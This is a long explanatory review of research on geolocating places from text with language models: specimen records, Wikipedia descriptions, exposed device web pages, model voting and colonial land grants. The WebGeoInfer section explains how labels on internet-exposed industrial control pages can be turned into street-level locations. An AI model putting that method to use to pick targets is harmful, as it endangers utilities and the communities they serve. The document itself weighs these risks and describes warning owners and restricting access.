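A relative description such as "5 km north of the bridge at Tarnwick" has an anchor (the bridge), a distance and a direction. It also has an extent, which is the area the words could reasonably cover. The extent depends on how precise the distance and direction are and how large the anchor is.

Suppose that the bridge at Tarnwick, an invented place, lies at 45.000° north and 10.000° east. A degree of latitude is about 111 km, so moving 5 km north adds 0.045° and gives a point at 45.045° north. But "5 km" may be a rounded figure for anything from 4.5 to 5.5 km, and "north" may cover any direction closer to north than to north-east or north-west, which is 22.5° to either side. The possible locations then form a curved strip. The smallest box around it has these edges, measured from the bridge:

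- north: 5.5 km
- south: 4.5 × cos 22.5° ≈ 4.2 km, still to the north of the bridge
- east and west: 5.5 × sin 22.5° ≈ 2.1 km on each side

The box runs from 45.037° to 45.050° north and from 9.973° to 10.027° east, and covers just under 6 square kilometres. If the anchor were the whole town of Tarnwick, reaching 2 km from its centre in every direction, each edge would move out by 2 km and the box would cover about 44 square kilometres.

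Real descriptions are less precise than this. In their study of unlisted place names, Fernando and colleagues compared the directions and distances in New Zealand plant collectors' notes with the recorded coordinates. Half of the directions were off by more than 47°, and a tenth of the distances were off by more than 4 km. Allowing for errors this large would expand the box around the spot north of the bridge to about 110 square kilometres. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the coordinates, so the descriptions were probably a little more accurate than this.

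### Separating knowledge from geometry

To locate a place from such a description, a model has to know where the anchor is and then work out the place's position relative to it. Masis and O'Connor (2025), in *Coordinates from Context*, tested these two abilities separately. They used 1,000 descriptions from English Wikipedia, such as "about midway between Winsford and Crewe", and left out the name of the place described. The correct bounding boxes came from OpenStreetMap, a public map database.

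Masis and O'Connor first gave three open-weight models only the name and country of each place. The centres of the boxes the models returned were off by 222 to 333 km on average. When the models instead received the description and the true coordinates of every place it mentioned, the average error fell to between 36 km for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 92 km for the largest Llama model, which has 405 billion parameters. The researchers conclude that the models are better at inferring locations than at recalling them.

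The largest model's results fit this conclusion less well. Its average error was 69 km when it was given the description without any coordinates, which was lower than its error with the coordinates and far lower than the 264 km from the place's name. It could evidently locate the neighbouring places fairly well, even when it could not reliably locate the place itself. It may also have recognised some of the Wikipedia sentences despite the missing names, in which case part of its success came from memory.

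A working system has to find the anchors itself, so users should expect an error above 36 km. The team fine-tuned two smaller models and replaced the true anchor coordinates with results from Google Maps. The average error rose from 28 to 152 km for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 136 to 241 km for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Qwen model's error reached 628 km when a language model supplied the anchor coordinates instead. The choice of geocoder had a very large effect, as it did in the tests on ambiguous names.

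The boxes were rough. With Google Maps, about 20% of the area inside the smaller Qwen model's boxes belonged to the described places, and the boxes covered 38% of those places' area, for an F1 of 0.27. The earlier method, which parses descriptions with a hand-written grammar, scored 0.24. It had the advantage of receiving exact outlines of the anchors, but it answered only 53% of cases, compared with 91% for Qwen.

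Some of the largest errors came from a missing minus sign, the same mistake that put Breton towns east of Greenwich in the French test. One error of 10,000 km adds 10 km to the average over 1,000 descriptions, so a few missing minus signs could account for much of the averages above. The study doesn't report medians, which would show the typical error. The models also tended to use the outermost anchors as the edges of the box, so a village between two towns would get a box that stretched from one town to the other.

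*ReaGeo* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters trained to turn an incomplete or colloquial description directly into the code for a cell on a map grid, without a separate lookup. Its training examples show where neighbouring addresses are in relation to each other. Skipping the lookup avoids the geocoder's errors, but the result then depends on the model's own knowledge of where things are, which was the weaker ability in the Wikipedia test.

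### Where collectors found their specimens

Museums and herbaria hold billions of records of plants, animals and other specimens, many made before satellite navigation. A note on a New Zealand fungus, for instance, gives its location as about 10 km north of Lake Wanaka, 1 km north of Makarora and near Pipson Creek. A trained person needs 5 to 15 minutes to convert one such note into a point with a circle of uncertainty around it. Other old documents, such as the land grants of colonial Virginia, describe locations in similar language.

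In *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models*, Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the conversion of these descriptions into coordinates. They took about 30,000 records each from New Zealand, Australia, the United States and Mexico, with the Mexican records in Spanish, and smaller sets from individual states. For each region, they fine-tuned a separate copy of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 70% of the records and tested it on another 15%. They compared these models mainly with GEOLocate, a rule-based program built for North American collections. In every region, simple gazetteer matching placed fewer records within 10 km of the correct location than GEOLocate did.

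| Region | Within 10 km: Mistral | Within 10 km: GEOLocate | Median error: Mistral | Median error: GEOLocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 70% | 45% | 3.6 km | 12.2 km |
| Australia | 54% | 42% | 8.5 km | 16.3 km |
| Mexico | 76% | 30% | 0.9 km | 54 km |
| United States | 35% | 56% | 19.2 km | 5.0 km |
| New York State | 85% | 56% | 0.08 km | 3.5 km |

Mistral did worse than GEOLocate only on the United States as a whole, where 30,000 records are spread very thinly. With 150,000 records, it placed 61% of locations within 10 km, more than GEOLocate did, but GEOLocate still placed more within 1 km (27% against 18%).

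General-purpose models did worse than the fine-tuned one. On 500 New Zealand records, GPT-5 placed at most 59% within 10 km and 10% within 1 km, while fine-tuned Mistral placed 71% and 31%. Local knowledge seems to explain this gap better than limits in the larger models' spatial reasoning, the explanation Fernando and colleagues give. When the team trained Mistral only on Australian records and tested it on New Zealand, it placed 2% of records within 10 km, and its average error exceeded 1,300 km. If training had mainly taught the model to handle distances and directions, it should have done much better on the New Zealand records.

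A test on distances supports the same conclusion. The team removed the stated distances from 59 New Zealand descriptions, so that "30 miles S of Auckland City" became "S of Auckland City". Mistral's accuracy fell only slightly and GPT-4o's rose, so neither model can have relied heavily on the distances. Mistral did do better on longer descriptions, placing 77% of those over 120 characters within 10 km, against 49% of those under 30. The long descriptions contain more distances and directions but also more place names, and the names probably account for most of the difference.

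The median error of 83 metres in New York is suspiciously small, since few written descriptions specify a spot that precisely. Collectors return to the same sites, and the team removed identical descriptions but apparently not different descriptions of the same point, so some test records may have described sites that were also in Mistral's training data. However, the New Zealand version did about as well on two other collections from the country, with average errors of 23 and 43 km, compared with 42 km on the original collection. It had clearly learned more than the habits of one herbarium, although collectors from different institutions may also visit the same sites.

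The most serious failing for a museum is that the model returns a point without any measure of uncertainty. It placed one record from the Mojave Desert 916 km from the correct location, and a curator would have seen nothing in the answer to suggest it needed checking.

### Names missing from every gazetteer

When the anchor is missing from the gazetteer, as "Cabstand" was, the calculation can run in reverse. If a collector found a plant one mile south-east of a survey marker, and the plant's coordinates are known, the marker must be about one mile north-west of the plant. Several such notes can narrow the location considerably.

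In the 2026 study, Fernando and colleagues first estimated how often specimen descriptions mention places missing from gazetteers. They searched three gazetteers for the place names in 13,746 descriptions and failed to find 520. In a hand-checked sample of 50, 30 were real unlisted names, including farm stations, a tearoom and a youth camp. The others were misspellings, abbreviations and similar false alarms. This suggests that about 2% of the descriptions mention an unlisted place, in a country with a good national gazetteer.

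Nobody has reliable coordinates for unlisted places, so the team used 365 listed places and hid their locations. Each appeared in at least three notes. The team gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 the notes and the specimens' coordinates, but replaced the place's name with the invented "Kolombo" to prevent the model from recalling the answer. For one small settlement, the three notes described specimens near it, 1 km east of it and west of it. GPT-5.1 reasoned that the settlement had to lie between the eastern and western specimens, chose a point close to the specimen described as near, and was 0.8 km off. Because the names were hidden, this test gives stronger evidence of spatial reasoning than the Wikipedia test or the specimen test, in which a model could use prior knowledge of the places.

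The team compared GPT-5.1 with two conventional methods. One draws the region that each note allows and looks for the area where all the regions overlap. It gave no answer for 108 of the 365 places, because a single inaccurate note can leave no overlap at all. The other, a probability model, tolerates such conflicts by scoring every possible location. For a note with a direction and a distance, the score is

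score = −(direction error)² / (2 × 47²) − (distance error)² / (2 × 4²)

with the errors in degrees and kilometres. The 47 and the 4 are the margins measured from other notes in the collection. A location that matches the note exactly scores 0. One that is off by 47° and 4 km scores −1, which makes it about 2.7 times less likely. For "near", the score falls steadily with distance. The model adds up the scores from all the notes and picks the location with the highest total.

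The probability model was the most precise at short distances. When GPT-5.1 explained its reasoning instead of giving only coordinates, the share of its answers within 1 km of the correct location fell from 31% to 28%, but its median error improved slightly, from 1.85 to 1.80 km. With explanations, its average error was 5.9 km, compared with 9.0 km for the probability model, so it made fewer very large errors.

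The difference in large mistakes plausibly arose because GPT-5.1 tended to disregard notes that conflicted with the others, whereas the probability model counts every note. For places where the notes gave only directions, the probability model's average error was 35 km, compared with 6.5 km for GPT-5.1. "North of" without a distance fits every point along a line equally well, and nothing in the formula favors a sensible distance. The team plans to combine the two methods, which might keep the strengths of both.

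Real unlisted names would often be harder to locate than these. The test required each name to appear in at least three notes, which excluded most of the candidates. Another 1,204 listed names in the same collection appeared in only one or two. GPT-5.1 also received exact coordinates for every specimen, which a reader of an ordinary web page would not have.

The people who wrote these texts were also trying to record a location. Engineers label machines so that colleagues can find them, and collectors describe a site for other scientists. Someone who mentions a bakery in a forum post usually isn't trying to record where it is, and may leave out details that these methods need. Masis and O'Connor warn that their approach could expose the locations of social media users, but they tested it only on English Wikipedia. The specimen records came from four countries, three of them English-speaking.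 This evidence is too narrow to establish how accurate the methods are on informal writing or in most of the world's languages.

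## A field study of web pages that reveal where a device is

Many office buildings, pumping stations and solar farms have a small computer that lets staff read temperatures or switch equipment on and off through a web page. Administrators usually label each of these remote management devices, often with the name of a school or a plant, to tell them apart. If the page is open to the internet, strangers can read the label too. Yang and colleagues built WebGeoInfer, published in August 2025, to infer the devices' locations from such labels. It did so for 5,435 devices in 94 countries and 2,056 cities.

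The study began with 89,477 real pages that had enough text to analyse, rather than a labelled benchmark. WebGeoInfer found a location for about 6% of these pages. It cannot locate the many device pages that contain no clue to a place.

### From a label to a point on the map

Suppose the county library service with the State St branch controls its heating through such a page, and someone has labelled the page "SPFD LIB boiler 2".

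WebGeoInfer first groups pages that have nearly the same underlying structure, which usually means they come from the same type of device. It then compares each page in a group with one reference page and keeps only the text that differs. This removes the menus and the manufacturer's name, which are the same on every page, but keeps the label and changing values such as the water temperature. The researchers therefore don't have to write separate rules for each manufacturer's layout. On 10,709 pages of 54 known types, the grouping produced 52 groups of two or more pages. WebGeoInfer can't extract anything from a page that resembles no other, because it has no reference page to compare it with.

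The next step searches the remaining text for 65 place words, such as "street", "library" and "airport", and sends any text that contains one directly to an online map. This step accounts for 2,305 of the devices, or 42%, and uses no language model. It probably also produces false matches, because the list includes "state", "drive", "path" and "terminal", which have other meanings on a machine's status page, as in "Pump state: on". The paper gives no separate accuracy for this step.

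"SPFD LIB" contains none of the 65 words, so the system submits it to a search engine. The results might include a paragraph about the libraries of Springfield, with their full names and perhaps a street. Six language models each extract a place from the results. If they disagree, the system takes a vote that gives more weight to the better models. The system located the other 3,130 devices this way.

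The online map may then return several candidates for a name such as State Street. WebGeoInfer chooses among them using four commercial databases that estimate where an internet address is in use. If most of the databases place the library's internet address in Massachusetts, the system picks the State Street there.

That last check is coarse. *IPGeoAI*, a paper from Meta (Kadimisetty, Yu and colleagues, 2026), describes finding the country or region of an internet address as arguably solved, but finding the city as still difficult. Internet providers assign addresses in blocks that cover many cities, and the link between an address and a city can change over time. The check can therefore separate Massachusetts from Illinois, but it will often fail to separate two neighbouring towns that both have a State Street. Address databases are particularly weak for mobile networks, which many devices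 in remote places use.

### What search and voting added

The table compares the accuracy of the full system with that of GPT-4o, the best single model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 equalled GPT-4o on countries.

| | Country | City | Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGeoInfer | 96.96% | 88.05% | 79.70% |
| Best single model | 95.03% | 86.42% | 78.20% |
| Difference in points | 1.93 | 1.63 | 1.50 |

Yang and colleagues write that combining models helped most at street level, where single models struggle. That may be true of the weaker models, one of which scored 41.87% on streets. But the gain over GPT-4o was smaller at street level than at the other two levels.

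Search made a far bigger difference. The team also tested the models on the label text alone, without search results. With search, country accuracy was 34 to 48 percentage points higher, depending on the model, and city accuracy was up to 49 points higher. GPT-4o must therefore have scored between 47% and 61% on countries without search.

A large effect is plausible, because a model needs some outside text to connect a private abbreviation with a place. The models also had to read that text well. Given the same search results, an older name tagger did worse than the models at every level, especially on streets. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and might decode more labels without search. But a boiler room in a small town may not appear in any model's training data, so search will probably remain useful.

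Neither of the paper's ablations removes the check against address databases, so its contribution is unknown.

### How the test set affects the scores

The accuracy figures come from a gold standard of 1,408 pages, not from the 5,435 located devices. The team selected these pages because they contained recognisable place information. At least two annotators looked at each page independently, and the team kept only the pages on which they agreed completely. Requiring full agreement makes the answers more reliable but removes the pages that are hardest to interpret. WebGeoInfer named a city for 99.71% of the selected pages.

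If the street-level accuracy held for all 5,435 devices, about 1,100 would be placed on the wrong street. The real number could well be higher. Every page in the gold standard came with search results, so the scores probably don't measure accuracy well for the 2,305 devices that the keyword step found without a search.

A more serious problem is that the annotators took the reference answers from the same search results that the models read. If a search for "SPFD LIB" led to the library of the wrong Springfield, a careful annotator and a good model might both accept it, and the wrong answer would count as correct. Nobody contacted the owners or visited the sites to find out where the devices were, so the scores measure how well the system agrees with people who read the same results.

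The same flaw affects the ablation. The models without search were graded against answers taken from search, which put them at a disadvantage whenever the search results were misleading. Search probably still helps a great deal, but the reported gain of 34 to 48 points may be too high.

The team also used 100 pages of the gold standard to choose the voting weights and then included those pages in the final test. This should matter much less, since the weights take only three values and the 100 pages are 7% of the set.

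The country score is also less impressive than it looks because 4,219 of the 5,435 devices (78%) are in the United States. On a test set with the same mix, a program that always answered "United States" would be right about 78% of the time. Looking up the internet address would presumably do better, because such lookups are reliable for countries. Yang and colleagues had four internet address databases but did not report how accurate those were on their own. That would have been the most useful comparison, and it would probably have shown that the text adds little at country level but a lot at street level.

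The field study compared WebGeoInfer with three older methods: looking up who registered the internet address, reading place codes in hostnames, and running a name tagger over the page.

| Country level | Coverage | Published accuracy | Accuracy divided by coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration records | 79.10% | 51.95% | 66% |
| Hostname codes | 6.80% | 1.59% | 23% |
| Name tagger | 14.60% | 3.05% | 21% |
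| WebGeoInfer | 99.71% | 96.96% | 97% |

The paper defines accuracy as correct answers divided by answers given, but its figures for the older methods do not seem to follow that definition. If they did, the hostname method would have been wrong about the country in more than 98% of the cases it answered, which is hard to believe of a method that reads codes as clear as "chcgil". The figures make more sense as shares of all pages, including those without an answer. Dividing them by coverage, as in the last column, then gives the share of answers that were right. WebGeoInfer is still far ahead, mainly because it answers much more often, but the older methods' answers were right more often than the published figures suggest.

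This uncertainty also affects the comparison with GPT-4o. If the street-level accuracies are shares of all 1,408 pages, the full system got about 21 more pages right than GPT-4o. If they follow the paper's definition, the gain is about 49 pages, because the full system also gave a street for more of the pages (98.40%, against 95.79% for GPT-4o). Either gain is small for a system that runs six models, and the gain of 21 pages could be partly luck if the vote made nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

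The large American share may partly reflect the method. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports that the United States has 32% of the roughly 134,000 industrial control hosts exposed on the internet. Censys, a company that catalogues internet-connected machines, counts a broader range of equipment, so the two shares are not directly comparable. Still, WebGeoInfer's American share is more than twice as large, which suggests that the system finds American labels more easily. Its place words are English, and the team chose the 54 page types by hand for their consistent place information. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that address formats in other languages and scripts remain difficult. If the gold standard has the same mix as the located devices, only about 315 of its pages come from outside the United States, too few to show how well the system works in any other single country.

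### A check by telephone

An earlier study from Japan provides some of the outside evidence that WebGeoInfer lacks. In *Exposed Infrastructures* (2022), Sasaki, Fujita and colleagues examined 890 remote management devices whose pages were open to the internet, many of them at power plants and water facilities. They found the name of the facility or a related organisation on 712 of the pages.

The researchers then did by hand much of what WebGeoInfer does automatically. They searched the web for the names on the pages. If several facilities shared a name, they looked for further clues in pictures and maps on the page and in the registration record of the internet address. They left out devices at private homes and small solar installations, and traced the operators of 352 of the other 531 devices (66%).

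Next, Sasaki and colleagues telephoned the operators about 317 of these devices. They report that for 212, the person in charge confirmed the device was theirs. For 56, nobody they spoke to knew of such a device. The other calls were inconclusive because the operator refused to listen or the team could not find the right person. Of the 268 devices with a clear response, at least 79% had been traced to the right organisation. The share may be higher because staff at a large organisation do not always know what equipment it owns.

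This figure is similar to WebGeoInfer's street-level accuracy, but the two measure different things because the Japanese team looked for the responsible organisation, whose office may be far from the device. Their evidence is stronger, however, because it comes from the people who run the equipment. The study also gives a more realistic idea of coverage. It was not limited to pages with a clear place name, and a third of the devices remained untraced even though people did the searching.

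### What a label is worth to an attacker

Sasaki and colleagues also tested whether labels attract unwanted activity. They put decoy devices on the internet that imitated the management pages of invented airports, hospitals, power plants and similar facilities. Some decoys displayed everything, while others omitted the facility's name, omitted the picture of the device or hid the whole page behind a login box. The team filtered out automated traffic and recorded what the remaining visitors did.

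| What the decoy displayed | New visitors per day | Average number of actions | Average visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility name, picture and readings | 0.024 | 5.8 | 167 seconds |
| Picture and readings | 0.027 | 4.6 | 120 seconds |
| Readings only | 0.037 | 3.5 | 71 seconds |
| Login box only | 0.014 | 1.6 (login attempts) | 21 seconds |

The decoys without a facility name or picture had the most new visitors per day. But people who saw a name stayed longer and clicked more, which suggests that the name made the device more interesting once they had found it. Some visitors changed settings that would have switched real equipment on or off.

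The comparison has weaknesses. The decoys with names went online a year before the others, and visitors' habits may have changed in between. In December 2019, someone posted the address and invented facility name of one decoy on a hacker forum, and the burst of visitors that followed may have behaved differently from people who found a decoy on their own. With so few visitors per day, a handful of persistent ones could also have shifted the averages. The difference between a full page and a bare login box is large enough to take seriously, but the effect of the name alone is less certain.

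Location data could also help an attacker choose targets in a particular town or near a particular site. WebGeoInfer makes this possible for thousands of devices at once, and none of the decoy experiments measured this kind of targeting.

The potential harm is considerable. Kovacs (2026) reports in *CISA* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July 2026. According to Censys, attackers changed passwords to lock operators out and disconnected controllers, and some communities had to boil their water. These attacks relied on controllers that anyone could reach from the internet, and removing a town's name from a page would not have blocked that access.

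### What a label is worth to a defender

The same labels help people who want to warn the owner. About 70% of the exposed industrial hosts that Censys counted in 2026 were on consumer and mobile networks. The registration record for such an address often lists only the telecommunications company, which has no control over the equipment. Censys' *Research Report* (2024) found that web interfaces sometimes display a city or other clue to the owner, while the lower-level protocols that machines use to communicate with each other rarely do. Censys considers it impossible in many cases to notify anyone without such a clue.

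Censys' *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* describes how page titles made it possible to warn about exposed water systems. In October 2024, the company's researchers found nearly 400 pages that belonged to American water facilities, with the owner and location in the page title. Forty of the pages let any visitor control the equipment. The researchers gave the list, with the likely locations, to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which contacted its regional offices and the software's manufacturer. Nine days later, 24% of the systems were secure, and after about a month 58% were. By May 2025, fewer than 20 of the more than 300 open systems were still exposed.

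Warnings had a similar effect in Japan. The number of detectable devices fell by 58% when Sasaki and colleagues reached the person in charge, compared with 13% when operators received no warning. The real improvement may be smaller, because the researchers tracked devices partly by facility name. A device could disappear from their count if its operator deleted the name, even if the page was still open to everyone.

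Deleting labels gives an intruder less information about a device, but if the page stays open, it also makes it harder for anyone who notices the problem to find the owner.

### Public fragments and new knowledge

Yang and colleagues argue that their use of publicly accessible data "significantly reduces ethical risks". They add that such data is not protected information, and that this minimises the danger of surveillance or targeted attacks. The argument has some merit, because the team read the labels without breaking into anything and an attacker could have done the same. Studying the problem openly may also lead administrators to fix it.

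But the combined result is more sensitive than the separate pieces of public data. Before the study, a label was on one page, the building's full name was on another, and its coordinates were in a map database. WebGeoInfer joined them to show which building held the device at a given internet address, which no single source had shown. It did so for thousands of devices, which would have taken a person a very long time by hand. The paper warns in its introduction that exposed location data makes targeted attacks on valuable equipment more likely, usually without the administrator's knowledge. That warning is hard to reconcile with the claim that public availability keeps the danger small.

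An administrator who types "SPFD LIB boiler 2" is writing for a few colleagues who already know where the library is. The abbreviation gives the location some protection because outsiders need effort to decode it, and a system that decodes it automatically removes most of that protection.

The paper lists 520 devices, nearly 10% of the total, as home air conditioning, so some may be in private homes. For any that are, a correct street-level answer comes close to a home address, because it narrows the possible households to those on one street or fewer. The Japanese team excluded homes from its attempts to trace operators. Yang and colleagues describe no such exclusion. They present their work as a tool for regulators who would warn device owners, but they report no attempt to warn the owners of the devices they located.

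Their advice is sensible but brief. They recommend that administrators restrict who can open pages containing location information and enter as little sensitive detail as possible. They also recommend that manufacturers design the fields on these pages to steer users away from revealing too much, and ship devices with default settings that protect privacy.

The Japanese operators' responses show which parts of this advice people are likely to follow. Of the 93 operators Sasaki and colleagues advised, 40% had removed the facility name or planned to. The main obstacle was that staff needed the names for their work, which is why administrators had typed them in. Only 25% had restricted network access or planned to, since a firewall or private network costs money.

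Restricting access is nevertheless the better remedy, because staff can keep their labels while outsiders can't see them or the controls. Manufacturers could make this much more common by requiring a login from the start. Of the 890 Japanese devices, 61% required no login. A login also needs a strong password, and 34% of the operators interviewed admitted that theirs was the factory default or easy to guess.

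## Experiments on combining models and checking maps

In WebGeoInfer, voting among six models added less than two percentage points to the accuracy of the best single model, while web search added dozens of points. Other experiments help explain why. Adding a second model improves accuracy only if it is sometimes right when the first is wrong. A map lookup can supply coordinates that a model lacks, but it can also replace a reasonable guess with a distant place of the same name.

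### How a weighted vote works

An ensemble combines the answers of several models, or of several runs of one model. In a weighted vote, each candidate place gets a score:

score(place) = Σ weight × confidence

The sum covers the models that named the place. The weight reflects a model's past reliability, and the confidence, from 0 to 1, reflects its certainty about this answer. The place with the highest score wins.

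Suppose six models have weights of 2, 2, 1.5, 1, 1 and 1, and all have a confidence of 1. The two strongest choose Springfield, Massachusetts, which scores 4. The other four choose Springfield, Illinois, which scores 4.5 and wins. If the two strongest had a confidence of 0.9 and the others 0.7, Massachusetts would win by 3.6 to 3.15.

Whether Illinois's total weight of 4.5 should beat Massachusetts's 4 depends on how accurate the models are. If there are two possible places, equally likely beforehand, and the models err independently, the best weight for each model is proportional to the logarithm of its odds of being right. A model that is right two-thirds of the time has odds of 2 to 1, and one that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. Since 4 is 2 squared, the better model should get twice the weight. By the same rule, a weight of 1.5 corresponds to odds of 2.83 to 1, or being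 right 74% of the time. Multiplying the odds gives 4 × 4 = 16 for Massachusetts and 2.83 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 22.6 for Illinois, so Illinois has a 59% chance of being right. If the two strong models were right 90% of the time, Massachusetts would have a 78% chance, and a weight of 2 would be too low for them.

These calculations depend on the models making independent errors. If five models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. The majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single model, if the models share all their errors.

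Partly shared errors can be almost as damaging. Suppose 80 of 100 ambiguous names are easy and 20 are hard. Each model is right about 95% of the easy names and 20% of the hard ones, which again averages 80%, and all models that get a name wrong choose the same wrong place. A vote among five models gets 81% right, and a vote among thousands gets 80%, because the majority is then correct on every easy name and wrong on every hard one.

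*Odds Law* (2026) gives a general proof of this limit. If shared influences sometimes make the models more likely to be wrong than right, some errors remain however many models vote. If shared influences never go that far, more votes still lead to the right answer, only more slowly. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates the remaining error for one standard statistical model of shared influences:

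remaining error = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − accuracy) / √ρ)

Φ converts a position on the bell curve into the share of the curve below it, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. The strength of the shared influence, ρ, runs from 0 to 1. If each model is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.5, the remaining error is about 12%, even with an unlimited number of votes.

### A vote among seven older methods

Voting on place names worked well before chatbots were common. *How can voting mechanisms improve the robustness and generalizability of toponym disambiguation?* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) combined seven programs with quite different designs. Three (GENRE, BLINK and LUKE) link names to Wikipedia articles. The others were the neural network CamCoder and three sets of rules.

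Each program returned coordinates, and a clustering method grouped answers that lay within 10 km of each other. The centre of the largest group became the final answer. Comparing distances instead of names avoids mismatches when two programs label the same place differently. GENRE had three votes, BLINK and LUKE had two each, and the rest had one. GENRE's three votes formed a group by themselves, so the other programs could outvote it only if they agreed on another location and had more than three votes between them.

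Voting can pick the right location even when most of the programs are wrong, as long as they make different mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, an article about a South African chief, "SA" could match 58 entries in GeoNames. Only three of the seven programs placed it in South Africa, but they were still the largest group because the wrong answers were scattered.

Across 12 test sets with 98,300 names, the vote placed an average of 86% of names within 161 km of their correct locations, about 5% better than GENRE alone, and its mean error was 57% lower than GENRE's. The team chose the programs and their weights after many experiments. If those experiments used the same test sets, the published gain is somewhat too high. Two years later, a single fine-tuned language model with geocoders outperformed the vote.

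### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may be less independent than the seven older programs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies, which suggests that although newer models will make fewer mistakes, those mistakes will not be more independent.

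Later measurements also suggest that different models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because one wrong option was attractive. For a place name, the attractive wrong answer is probably the most famous place with that name. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. Among human forecasters, it is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

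Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics then gives

effective votes = number of models / (1 + (number of models − 1) × correlation)

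which is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. At the same correlation, no number of models would be worth more than 2.6 independent votes.

*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) notes that the well-known successes of voting mostly come from comparing repeated runs of a model with a single run of the same model. These results do not show whether a vote among different models beats the best of them. Kohli and the Colombian study did compare such a vote with the best single model.

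| Test | Models voting | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

For 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but voting did not reliably select that answer. Weighting barely helped. Kohli estimated how accurate a group of independent models with the same individual error patterns would have been, and the weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap to that estimate.

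The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because nobody knows in advance which model will be best. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was best on the first set of sentence pairs, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on the second. The nine models averaged 67.5% on the first set, and the vote scored more than four points higher. Voting therefore protects reasonably well against choosing a poor model, but does little to improve on a model already known to be good.

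None of these tests used place names. *The World As Large Language Models See It* (Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues, 2025) provides a small geographical example. The team asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 times each for the coordinates of St. Anne's Column, a monument in Innsbruck. On average, GPT-4o's answers were 214 metres too far north and Gemini's were 316 metres. Averaging the two models' answers would still leave an error of about 265 metres. The team suspects that several better-known landmarks north of the column influenced both models.

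Repeated runs of one model can be even less independent. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used models to emulate individual voters, and Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of them. Five runs were no better than one at reducing the largest errors for any group. Repeated runs may be more useful for finding places, because coordinates can vary much more than a vote between two options.

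### Forty-three land grants in colonial Virginia

*Benchmarking large language models for geolocating colonial Virginia land grants* (Mioduski, 2025) tested this on summaries of land records from 1695 to 1732. The summaries describe the edges of each plot using surveyors' abbreviations, as in "Beg. on S. side the Black Water; to the Nottoway Path", where "Beg." means "beginning". Other summaries use "Sw." for "swamp". Many of the landmarks have since changed names or disappeared.

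Mioduski drew 125 grants at random from a volume of 5,471 and found mapped boundaries for 43 of them in a dataset from the non-profit One Shared Story. The centre of each mapped plot served as the correct answer. The maps also contain errors. In a separate sample, 90% of the centres were within about 6 km of the true position.

OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate model. In the single-call test, it read the summary and returned one pair of coordinates. In the ensemble, it answered the same request five times. If at least three answers formed a cluster within about half a kilometre, the program used the centre of the cluster as the final answer; otherwise it averaged all five. The table, compiled from Mioduski's results, also includes two simpler methods and models that could search Google's geocoder.

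| Method | Mean error | Median error | Within 10 km | Cost per grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, five calls combined | 19.2 km | 12.2 km | 35% | $0.20 |
| o3, one call | 23.4 km | 14.3 km | 30% | $0.13 |
| GPT-4o, one call | 27.9 km | 25.0 km | 16% | $0.001 |
| GPT-4.1, one call | 28.5 km | 25.4 km | 21% | $0.0005 |
| GPT-4.1 with geocoder | 37.2 km | 34.2 km | 16% | $0.003 |
| o4-mini, one call | 41.6 km | 27.4 km | 7% | $0.01 |
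| o4-mini with geocoder | 37.6 km | 33.6 km | 14% | $0.01 |
| Analyst's script | 71.4 km | 60.2 km | 5% | $3.26 |
| Centre of the named county | 80.3 km | 70.5 km | 5% | almost nothing |

Combining five calls reduced the mean error by 18%. The cost rose by only about half because each of the five calls used less reasoning than the single call. Raising the reasoning setting for a single call from lowest to highest used more than six times as much text but reduced the mean error by only 1 km.

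A statistical test comparing the two methods grant by grant gave p = 0.03, meaning that a result at least this favourable would occur about 3% of the time if combining calls made no difference. The published test statistic matches a one-sided test, which tests only for an improvement. A two-sided test, which also tests whether the ensemble is worse, would give about 0.06. The improvement is probably real, but 43 grants are too few to confirm it or to measure its size precisely.

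The five calls must have shared most of their error. If their errors had been independent, averaging five answers would have cut the typical error by about 55% (1 − 1/√5), but the actual reduction was 18%, or 23% compared with a single call at the same low reasoning setting. One call had a median error of 14 km, so three answers within half a kilometre were probably uncommon, and much of the gain may have come from averaging rather than voting. The paper does not report how often each rule applied.

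The comparison with the analyst is less impressive than it looks because the analyst was one freelancer who spent six hours writing and running a script for all 43 grants, not a historian tracing each boundary by hand. Mioduski calls this result an illustrative benchmark.

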